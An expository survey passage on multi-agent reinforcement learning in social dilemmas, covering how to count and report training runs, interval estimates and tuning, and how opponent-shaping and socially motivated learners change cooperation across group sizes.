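Merging all these measures into one index can hide low rewards. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to combine consumption, remaining resources, inequality and the time agents wait between meals. A single poor component pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, scores of 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Even so, some agents scored well by preserving the resource while earning little, and the researchers had to look at rewards separately to rule those agents out.

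### Averages that describe no run

Suppose ten groups train under identical conditions, and three end in full cooperation and seven in full defection. The average cooperation rate is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Reporting only "0.30 ± 0.48" could mislead a reader into thinking that all ten groups cooperate a little.

Training runs in repeated dilemmas tend to split between mutual cooperation and mutual defection because both can be self-sustaining. Stimpson and Goodrich's Q-learners split in this way, but the published curves show only averages. Averages can also hide differences between runs when a learner trains alone. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 deep Q-learners on a standard control task. The average score was about −425, while the most likely score was about −450 and a minority of learners reached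 −250.

The simplest way to show how runs differ is to plot each run's cooperation rate as a separate dot at each group size. With hundreds of runs, an experimenter can draw a curve showing the share of runs whose cooperation rate exceeds each level from 0 to 1. If the runs split into full cooperation and full defection, this curve is flat in the middle.

The main measure should be the share of runs that end cooperatively, which requires a definition of "cooperatively". This is hard to define consistently across group sizes because larger groups have more possible outcomes. Four cooperators and one free rider give a cooperation rate of 80%, so a 90% threshold would count that group as a failure, while a pair can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100% if each player always cooperates or always defects. It is safer to report how many runs ended with each number of regular cooperators. Wei and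 colleagues do this for their pairs, counting an agent as a cleaner if it cleans at least 50 times per episode on average.

### How many runs are enough

If a run ends cooperatively with probability p, all n runs fail to do so with probability (1 − p)^n. This stays above 5% until p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. If all of five runs end in defection, a probability of cooperation as high as 45% is still not excluded at the 95% level. With 60 runs the limit falls to 5%. The table applies the formula to the numbers of runs in published experiments.

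| Study | Runs per condition | Highest probability of cooperation not excluded if no run cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 5 | 45% |
| Wei and colleagues | 10 | 26% |
| Tcaci and Huyck | 100 | 3% |
| Stimpson and Goodrich | 200 | 1.5% |
| Barbosa and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The figure for Tcaci and Huyck applies to their averaged learning curves for three players. They present results for groups of 5, 7 and 25 as examples and do not say how many runs produced them.

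When only some runs cooperate, a Wilson interval for the proportion that do is a good choice, because it works for small samples and stays between 0% and 100%. If three of ten runs cooperate, the interval is 11% to 60%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals to estimate how likely a new training run is to succeed. With 50 runs, the interval is 0% to 7.1% if none succeeds and 92.9% to 100% if all do.

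Comparing two group sizes takes more runs than describing one. Suppose all five pairs cooperate, but only two of five larger groups do. If group size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 60% of runs to 40%, an experimenter needs about 95 runs at each group size.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that about 100 runs are needed to confirm an improvement of 2 percentage points and 16 to confirm one of 5. Those figures imply that scores differ between runs by a standard deviation of about 5 points. If half the runs of a dilemma end in full cooperation and half in defection, the standard deviation is 50 points. Confirming a 5-point difference would then take about 100 times as many runs, or 1,600 at each group size. However,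 simulations of matrix games take little compute, and effects of group size may be much larger than 5 points, which would take fewer runs to confirm.

Averaging over many runs gives a precise mean, but its small error bar gives almost no indication of how much the runs differ. Barbosa and colleagues report the mean and its standard error over 1,000 games. If the mean is 35%, the standard error is at most about 1.5 points, even if 350 games end in full cooperation and 650 in full defection.

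### What counts as a run

Five players who learn together share a history, so five runs with five players each provide five independent results, not 25. Similarly, test episodes with the same trained agents do not count as separate training runs. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues test their agents over 500 episodes and find that the agents use up the last apple in 13.2% of them. This is a precise estimate for those agents, but running more episodes cannot show how often a new training run would produce agents like them.

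*What Broke & Why* warns against using the fluctuation of one run's score over time to decide how many runs are needed. The score of a group that has settled on defection might hardly fluctuate, even if the group in the next run would cooperate.

### Guidance from single-agent research

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long worried about small numbers of runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing only the random seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that most papers still used 3 to 10 runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and concluded that reliable comparisons of median scores would need 50 to 100 runs. Because few laboratories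 could do that many, they recommended intervals, curves of the kind described above, and the interquartile mean, which averages the results after discarding the top and bottom quarters.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for a single dilemma. If 5 of 20 groups cooperate fully and 15 defect, it discards all five cooperative groups and is zero. Agarwal and colleagues designed it for results pooled across many tasks, where a few very easy or very hard tasks can dominate the average. Patterson and colleagues caution against using it just to reduce the number of runs needed, because the discarded runs may be the ones that matter.

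They recommend the bootstrap as the default way to calculate an interval. The experimenter draws n runs at random from the n actual runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. The method needs few assumptions, but it can only reuse outcomes that have already occurred. If the players defected in all five runs, every resample consists of defection, and the interval for the share of cooperative runs is 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval is therefore safer for a share of runs.

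Patterson and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem in a single-agent task where about 5% of deep Q-learners did very badly. A sample of ten runs misses such failures about 60% of the time. In their example, the bootstrap interval was not accurate until there were about 20 runs. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments, compared 3 runs with 20. On two of its eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs because the first three happened to agree. On most of the others, going beyond five runs helped little. Five runs can be enough when results differ only in degree, but five similar runs do not rule out a different outcome in the sixth.

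An experiment with four group sizes can also involve six pairwise comparisons. If these are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. A single test for a trend across all sizes, chosen before seeing the data, is often simpler.

### When to stop training

Souly and colleagues trained their learners "until convergence" without giving a criterion. Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments used an explicit stopping rule, which others can apply and criticise.

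Patterson and colleagues advise training for longer than seems necessary to see whether the learning curve has levelled off. If training stops too early, a dilemma can look solved when it isn't. In Harvest, a second game that Wei and colleagues used, apples grow back more slowly when few are left. The independent learners' total reward rose quickly to a peak, then fell well below it as training continued. If the researchers had stopped near the peak, they would have concluded that these learners managed the resource well.

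A flat curve does not prove that a group has finished changing. Barbosa and colleagues cite work by Glance and Huberman in which groups stay near cooperation or defection for long periods and then switch quickly. An average over many runs can also be flat because as many groups are moving towards cooperation as away from it. One check is to double the training time and report how many runs change category in the second half.

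The final score should average several late measurements. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, individual deep Q-learners' scores still fluctuated near the end of training, typically with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points. Using each run's best measurement instead would be a serious mistake, because Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the maximum rather than the final score could reverse the ranking of two algorithms. In a dilemma, learners that start at random cooperate 50% of the time, so a run that declines steadily to full defection would still have a maximum cooperation rate of at least 50%.

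### Testing the trained group

Exploration during the test can distort a comparison of group sizes. If learners that have settled on defection still cooperate 5% of the time because of exploration, normalised welfare in the additive Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.05 at any group size. In Snowdrift, it is 0.10 with two players, 0.23 with five and 0.40 with ten, even though none of them has learned to cooperate. An experimenter who left exploration on could mistake this increase for a benefit of larger groups. Tcaci and Huyck measured cooperation while their learners were still learning and exploring.

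Setting ε to zero removes exploratory moves from the test of ε-greedy learners. For learners with stochastic policies, however, always taking the most probable action can change the behaviour completely. For example, under the recovery rule that Barbosa and colleagues' best groups learned, each player cooperates with a probability of about 60% after a round in which nobody or everybody cooperated. If the players always took the most probable action, a group that started from full defection would cooperate fully in every later round. The test would then show perfect cooperation in a group that never sustained it. Such learners should keep sampling actions from their learned probabilities during the test.

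The same example shows why the starting situation matters. With the rounded policies, a group that starts with four cooperators stays at 80% instead of reaching 100%. An experimenter can test each group from several starting situations, including universal cooperation and universal defection.

Testing a trained group together shows what those learners achieve as a group, while mixing players from different groups shows whether their habits work with strangers. The two tests can give very different results. Calvano and colleagues' firms, for example, lost most of their extra profit when they met new rivals. Mixing also makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Ten trained groups of five can supply 787,500 different test groups in which every player comes from a different group, but these still represent only ten training runs. Barbosa and colleagues avoided this problem by training new groups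 for every test.

### Tuning every group size equally

Training settings that work well with two players may work poorly with more, as Calvano and colleagues found in three-firm markets. Souly and colleagues list one set of PPO settings and do not mention tuning it for each group size. Any difference they found between group sizes could therefore be partly due to how well the settings suit each size.

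Tuning can also inflate the measured rate of cooperation. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings with five runs each, and every run has a 10% chance of ending cooperatively, whatever the setting. There is then an 82% chance that at least one setting produces two or more cooperative runs, in which case reporting only the best setting would give a rate of at least 40% instead of the true 10%. If the experimenter tuned only the two-player game this way, cooperation could seem to drop sharply in larger groups even if the true rate were the same.

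Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that avoids this. The experimenter uses one set of runs to choose the settings, checks that the best values are not at the edge of the range tried, and then starts fresh runs for the reported result. In a study of group size, every N should get the same range of settings and the same number of trials. Selecting settings for cooperation shows how cooperative learners can be at each size, while selecting for each learner's own reward against fixed partners comes closer to showing how competent independent learners behave. Reporting the results for all settings lets readers see whether the effect of group size depends on which settings are chosen.

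### A checklist for judging a claim

These questions apply to any paper that reports an effect of group size on cooperation among independent learners.

- **Group size.** How many players' actions enter one payoff? If a larger population still plays in pairs, the result concerns population size.
- **Payoffs.** What stays fixed as N grows? If the ratio of private cost to gain changes, it could explain the result on its own.
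- **Baseline.** Do the two-player groups cooperate often enough for a decline to be visible?
- **Welfare.** Which outcomes count as 0 and 1? Raw totals are not comparable across group sizes.
- **Chicken.** How often does nobody cooperate, and does the same player always do the work? The cooperation rate answers neither question.
- **Runs.** How many independent training runs are there at each N? Players, episodes and repeated tests do not count.
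- **Distribution.** Can the reader see individual runs or the share that ended cooperatively? A mean of 0.30 could describe very different results.
- **Uncertainty.** Does the interval leave room for the opposite conclusion? With five runs per group size, it often will.
- **Training.** Is there a stated stopping rule, and did larger groups get enough experience to learn as much as smaller ones?
- **Test.** Were learning and exploration off, and had the players trained together?
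- **Tuning.** Did every group size get the same search for good settings, followed by fresh runs?

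## Testing learners that anticipate or care about the others

When a group of independent learners does badly, either the game is hard for any learner or other kinds of learner would find a better outcome. An experimenter can find out which by keeping the payoffs and group size fixed and changing only the learners. If another kind of learner earns more in total, independent learning lowered the group's total payoff by at least the difference, provided that the other learners did not have more training or information.

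Researchers have tried two main changes. One is opponent shaping, in which a learner still maximises its own reward but accounts for how its behaviour changes what the others learn. The other is to give learners a social preference, so they put some weight on the others' rewards.

### LOLA: looking one update ahead

A naive learner with parameters θ₁ raises its own expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats the partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. LOLA, the method for which Foerster and colleagues used naive learners as a baseline, raises

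V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next. Each update has three parts:

1. Calculate the partner's next step.
2. Work out one's own payoff after that step.
3. Differentiate this payoff with respect to θ₁, including the effect of θ₁ on the partner's step.

A small example shows how a naive learner and a LOLA learner differ. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. The partner cooperates with probability x, and the learner returns cooperation with probability d but never cooperates after a defection. Ignoring discounting, the learner earns 2x − dx per round and the partner earns 2dx − x. A naive learner follows the slope of its payoff with respect to d, which is −x, so it reciprocates less and less. A LOLA learner also takes into account the partner's next step, which changes x by α(2d − 1),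 an amount that increases with d. With x = 0.3, d = 0 and α = 0.1, the naive slope is −0.3 and the LOLA slope is +0.2, so the LOLA learner starts to reciprocate.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that two LOLA learners cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they anticipated a few naive updates, but earned little when they anticipated many. A policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead extorted a naive learner by making cooperation the learner's best choice while often defecting itself. When two such policies played each other, each tried to extort the other.

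LOLA needs to know the other players' parameters, and with N players it has N − 1 updates to predict.

### SHAPER: training on whole learning histories

SHAPER, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, introduced, does not need the others' parameters. It learns how they respond by watching them learn from start to finish:

1. A trial begins with new naive learners and an empty memory for SHAPER.
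2. The players complete an episode, and the naive learners update their policies.
3. SHAPER keeps its memory but not yet its lessons: its parameters stay fixed while the next episode begins.
4. After the last episode, SHAPER updates its parameters to raise its total reward over the whole trial.

SHAPER therefore gains from sacrificing reward early if this teaches the others to act in ways that earn SHAPER more later. Memory within an episode lets SHAPER reward or punish recent actions, and memory across episodes lets it track how the others are changing.

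With two players, the results depended heavily on the game. In a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, whereas naive learners in SHAPER's place earned about 6. In the Coin Game, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4.

### Groups of three to five

Souly and colleagues extended both methods to groups. They used the additive Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Tragedy of the Commons and a Stag Hunt, each with three, four and five players. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter loses 3, and if enough players hunt, everyone receives 6 times the fraction of players who hunted.

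Each trial had 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds. The independent baseline were naive learners with small recurrent neural networks, which could remember more than the last round and kept their memory between episodes. PPO updated them after each episode until they converged. Their discount factor of 0.96 was high enough for full cooperation to be an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes.

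Global welfare was higher in most games when one SHAPER played among naive learners than when all players were naive, and SHAPER usually did better than LOLA. The advantage shrank as players were added. SHAPER exploited its co-players in every three-player game but less reliably in larger groups, and it did worst in the Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons.

Souly and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. They credit model-based methods, the class that includes LOLA, in the abstract, but their results favour SHAPER, which is model-free. They also write that shaping consistently raised welfare, but in the caption to their main chart they write that neither method improved on the baseline as the number of players grew. Because the welfare charts have an undefined scale and come from only five runs per condition, the experiment is better evidence of how the methods rank than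 of how much welfare independent learning loses.

SHAPER also had much more experience than the learners it faced. A naive learner played 100,000 rounds in a trial. SHAPER was trained with an evolutionary method that tried 100 variants in each generation, so a single generation took at least 10 million rounds.

### Why four players can be harder than five

The Tragedy of the Commons requires at least three cooperators in groups of both four and five. At least three players cooperate in 5 of the 16 possible combinations of actions with four players (31%), and in 16 of the 32 with five players (50%). Souly and colleagues conclude that the larger group can discover a good outcome more easily.

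The group of five succeeds more often under random play, but its players have no stronger incentive to contribute. With a threshold of three, a player's contribution is decisive only if exactly two others contribute. Under random play, the chance of this is 37.5% in both groups. A contributor gives up 3 and gains 5 × 0.375 ≈ 1.9 on average, so a naive learner does better to defect in either group.

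The Stag Hunt has a similar irregularity. Souly and colleagues describe the hunt as needing more than half of the players, but their formula requires only two out of four. When exactly two of four players hunt, each earns 6 × 2/4 − 3 = 0, the same as if nobody had hunted. A hunter whose choice decides whether the hunt succeeds gains 1 with three players and 0.6 with five. If they ran the formula as written, players have the weakest reason to cooperate in the four-player game.

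### Why one shaper loses influence

SHAPER has only one action each round to reward or punish all its co-players. In the additive Prisoner's Dilemma, its cooperation gives each co-player 2 points, and a co-player gives up 1 point by cooperating. In a pair, a SHAPER that copies its partner's last move returns 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 points each time the partner cooperates, well above the 1 point the partner gives up.

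With more players, SHAPER has to choose a rule such as "cooperate if at least two of the others did". If the other naive learners act at random, one learner's choice decides SHAPER's response at most half of the time with three or four players, and 37.5% of the time with five. The expected return from cooperating falls to 0.96 with three or four players and 0.72 with five, less than the learner gives up by cooperating.

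If the other learners already cooperate reliably, SHAPER can cooperate only when all of them do. Each learner's choice then determines whether SHAPER cooperates, and the return is again 1.92 at any group size. One shaper may therefore be able to maintain cooperation in a large group but not to start it. This is only a rough guide, because SHAPER can respond to more than the last round.

### Groups with several shapers

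In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. The payoffs suggest this is because each SHAPER that defects lowers normalised welfare (the share of players who cooperate) by 1/N, but without any SHAPERs the naive learners have little reason to cooperate. If two out of three players defect, the only cooperator earns 0, less than the 1 it would earn if everyone defected, so it has no reason to keep cooperating.

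In Snowdrift, more SHAPERs raised welfare. The group needs only one shoveller, and additional SHAPERs helped to settle which naive learner it would be.

Adding SHAPERs did not raise welfare in the two games where a majority had to cooperate. Two SHAPERs could coordinate in a group of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but SHAPERs failed to coordinate in larger groups.

Souly and colleagues also evolved the SHAPERs in each group together, keeping the most successful groups and never mixing SHAPERs from different ones. The results may therefore overstate how well separately trained SHAPERs would coordinate.

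### Cooperation in mixed populations

Meulemans and colleagues looked for the conditions under which learners that anticipate one another cooperate. Like SHAPER, their method, COALA-PG, trains an agent over many episodes of its co-players' learning, but it uses policy gradients instead of evolution.

Naive learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel. An action immediately affects only its own game, but through the update it affects every game in the next episode. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with the later rewards from all the parallel games and gives the current game correspondingly less weight. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current episode too much weight, and agents trained with it ended up defecting in the same experiment.

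The experiments used Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, with a constant added to the payoffs. Learning-aware agents extorted naive ones. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, they began to cooperate. A population of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection, while a mixture of learning-aware and naive agents cooperated. In the mixture, learning-aware agents practice influencing a learner by playing against naive agents, and other learning-aware agents make extortion unprofitable.

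This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that a minority of SHAPERs was best, but the mechanism differs. Meulemans and colleagues' agents met in pairs, and the learning-aware ones cooperated with each other. In Souly and colleagues' groups, too many SHAPERs exploited too few naive learners.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models against varied co-players using ordinary decentralised reinforcement learning, and the agents came to cooperate. The agents learned to adapt to a co-player within an episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and their attempts to shape one another led to cooperation. Training against varied co-players seems to have produced the kind of shaping that LOLA achieves with an explicit model of the partner's next update.

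### Shaping with up to ten agents

Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced, is cheap enough to use in larger groups. It changes the advantage in a policy gradient update to

Aᵢ + βγ × (sum of i's discounted past advantages) × (sum of the others' current advantages),

where β sets the strength of the second term. If the game has gone better than player i expected, the term favours actions that help the others. If it has gone worse, it favours actions that hurt them. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners ended up close to tit for tat.

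Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share apples that stop growing back if the agents eat too many. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploitative agents. On a scale where random play scores 0, the copies scored 1.63 each, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they don't show how well a typical run performs.

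Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) compared group sizes in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, which simulates companies that can spend money on limiting climate damage and investors who choose between the companies. They kept the starting capital fixed and raised the number of agents to ten. Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high at every group size. PPO agents that each maximised the sum of everyone's rewards failed to find the best outcome when there were more than four agents.

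Those PPO agents failed even though they were not selfish. Duque and colleagues suspect that as the group grows, an agent finds it harder to tell how its own actions affect the total reward. Independent learners in large groups may have a similar difficulty in addition to their conflicting interests.

Network sharing complicates the comparison. All companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one network, and so did all investors, while the main PPO agents learned separately because sharing made them worse. Advantage Alignment also has a temporary bias towards cooperation. Early in training, agents keep doing better than their value estimates, so their past advantages are positive and each agent favours actions that help the others. The bias fades as the estimates become more accurate. Part of the method's success may therefore come from agents caring about the others early in training,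 rather than from anticipating how the others will learn.

### Adding the others' rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) studied learners that care about the others without seeing their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same predictor to what it sees the others do. It can add the result to its own reward or use it only to weight its policy updates. Independent PPO learners were the baseline, and after tuning, every condition had eight runs with fresh seeds.

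The game Escape Room was tested with the widest range of group sizes. A door opens if at least half of the agents pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent standing at the door when it opens gets 10. An agent can't pull the lever and collect the 10 in the same step, so independent learners have no immediate reason to pull. The table gives total reward as a percentage of the best possible.

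| Agents | Best possible total | Independent PPO | Benevolence in the policy update | Best version with a social term in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| 5 | 17 | −1% | 93% | 100% |
| 7 | 26 | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 45 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| 12 | 54 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The independent learners lost essentially all the available welfare at every size, so this game cannot show whether their loss grows with the group.

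In the policy update, an agent adds α times the average of the other agents' scores to its own score, so each of their scores has a weight of α/(N − 1). With α = 3, this weight is 0.75 in a group of five and 0.27 in a group of twelve. Mohamed and colleagues give this dilution as the reason the policy-side method fails in large groups.

Averaging cannot be the whole reason, because the social terms in the reward also divide by N − 1. Those terms, however, preserve the size of the benefit. When a pull opens the door, about half of the group gets 10, so the others gain 5 on average with three, five or seven agents and 5.5 with twelve, while the puller loses 1. The policy-side method removes this ratio of about five to one because it first rescales every agent's scores to the same spread.

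The two columns also involve different preferences. With three or more agents, the successful reward-side learners were averse to inequality, while the policy-side figures are for benevolence, which values the others' average outcome. Inequality aversion achieved nothing in the policy update at any group size. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of where the social term enters.

### How much independent learners lose in Clean Up

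Clean Up, the apple-picking and river-cleaning game that Wei and colleagues used with pairs, gives a better measure of the welfare that independent learners lose, because these learners earn something at every group size. The table shows the group's total return.

| Agents | Independent PPO | Benevolence in the policy update | Benevolence in the reward, with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 768 | 1,010 |
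| 5 | 248 | 1,286 | 1,530 |
| 7 | 313 | 1,953 | 2,609 |

With three agents, independent learners earned 37% of what the most benevolent learners earned. The share was 16% with five agents and 12% with seven. The baseline figures are uncertain by about 200 points either way, so the fall from five to seven could be noise. Even so, the independent learners clearly missed out on most of the welfare they could have had. The policy-side method earned 256 points per agent with three agents and 279 with seven, so there was no sign of dilution here.

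Outcomes were very unequal even when total rewards were high. In the right-hand column, the poorest agent earned nothing at any group size. With five agents, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards and their future prospects earned 1,353 in total, and their poorest member earned 252. They shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

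In Escape Room, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues spread the lever-pulling among agents by having them track who had been ahead in earlier episodes, but the group's total then fell about a quarter below the best possible. Agents now pulled the lever independently, so too many or too few often did. With five agents, each pulled at the first step 35% of the time, so exactly three, the number needed, did so in only 18% of episodes.

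### A welfare-maximising rule with one deviant

Learners can also maximise welfare without seeing the others at all. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, analyse a rule that uses only a player's own past actions and payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each player is either content or discontent:

- A content player repeats its action, apart from very rare experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent.
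- A discontent player acts at random. After receiving a payoff u, it becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where ε is a small number.

The rule favours high welfare because everyone has to become content for the group to settle. The chance that all N players do so at once is the product of their separate chances, ε^(N − W), where W is the sum of their payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 and ε = 0.01, this chance is 1% after mutual cooperation, 0.4% after one player defects alone and 0.06% after mutual defection. In the long run, as ε approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff. This result holds in games where any subgroup can always affect the payoff of someone outside it.

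These players have as little information as independent learners without memory of the others, so lack of information alone does not force a group into a bad outcome. The rule may be very slow in large groups, though, because a content player experiments with a probability of at most ε^N. At ε = 0.01, that is one in 10,000 with two players and one in 10 billion with five.

One player who does not follow the rule can ruin the result. If that player always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the other player learns to defect and gets a payoff of 0.8. If that player acts at random, the others never settle.

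A three-player example shows how a deviant can also damage the relationship between the other two. Once the third player always chooses the same action, nothing the second player does affects the first. The first player then switches actions to gain 0.1. This lowers the second player's payoff by 0.8, but the first player receives no signal of the harm.

A selfish deviant can profit by becoming content more selectively than the others, because the group then acts as though the deviant's payoff mattered more. Doubling the weight on that payoff can be enough to move the group from mutual cooperation to an outcome where the deviant defects and the other player cooperates, which raises the deviant's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8.

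Shah and Marden prove that the weakness is general. If a rule of this kind maximises welfare in every such game, some player in some game can gain by switching to another rule. In the proof, the deviating player feeds distorted payoffs into the same rule. The others cannot detect this, so the group maximises a total that includes the distorted payoffs. The theorem does not rule out a rule that is robust in one particular game, but it means that good results among identical learners are not evidence that the group can withstand a different learner.

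### When higher welfare comes from exploitation

A shaper that raises total welfare by exploiting others has arguably not produced cooperation, and this objection is strong in pairs. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's opponent averaged 0.1 per round, a tenth of its payoff under mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the shaper must have earned at least 3.7, so total welfare was nearly double that under mutual defection. In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Together they earned almost exactly as much as two naive learners, so shaping changed only who got the better role.

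The objection is weaker in larger groups, because exploited players also benefit from one another's cooperation. The table shows the additive Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs when one shaper always defects and everyone else in the group cooperates.

| Players | Each player if all defect | Each exploited cooperator | Shaper | Each player if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
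| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

With three or more players, the exploited learners earn less than the shaper but more than they would under mutual defection. Souly and colleagues report that naive players were heavily exploited in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. This describes their payoff relative to SHAPER's, not relative to the independent baseline.

In Snowdrift, too, a player who always shovels does better than if the road stayed blocked. Independent learners can settle into the same roles without a shaper, so a shaper raises welfare in this game only if it makes blocked roads less frequent.

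Exploiting others earns lower scores when several players attempt it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares learning methods by their average scores against one another. Adding SHAPER to the comparison in Chicken lowered the scores of all six other methods. The naive learner's score fell least, from 1.64 to 1.53, and the naive learner rose from fourth place to second. A likely explanation is that players trained to make others yield often collide when they meet, while a naive learner gives way.

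An experimenter can test the objection by training the same naive learners with and without the shaper and comparing the lowest payoff in each group. If the shaper raises the lowest payoff, it has helped even the players it exploits, but if it raises only the total, it may have gained at their expense.
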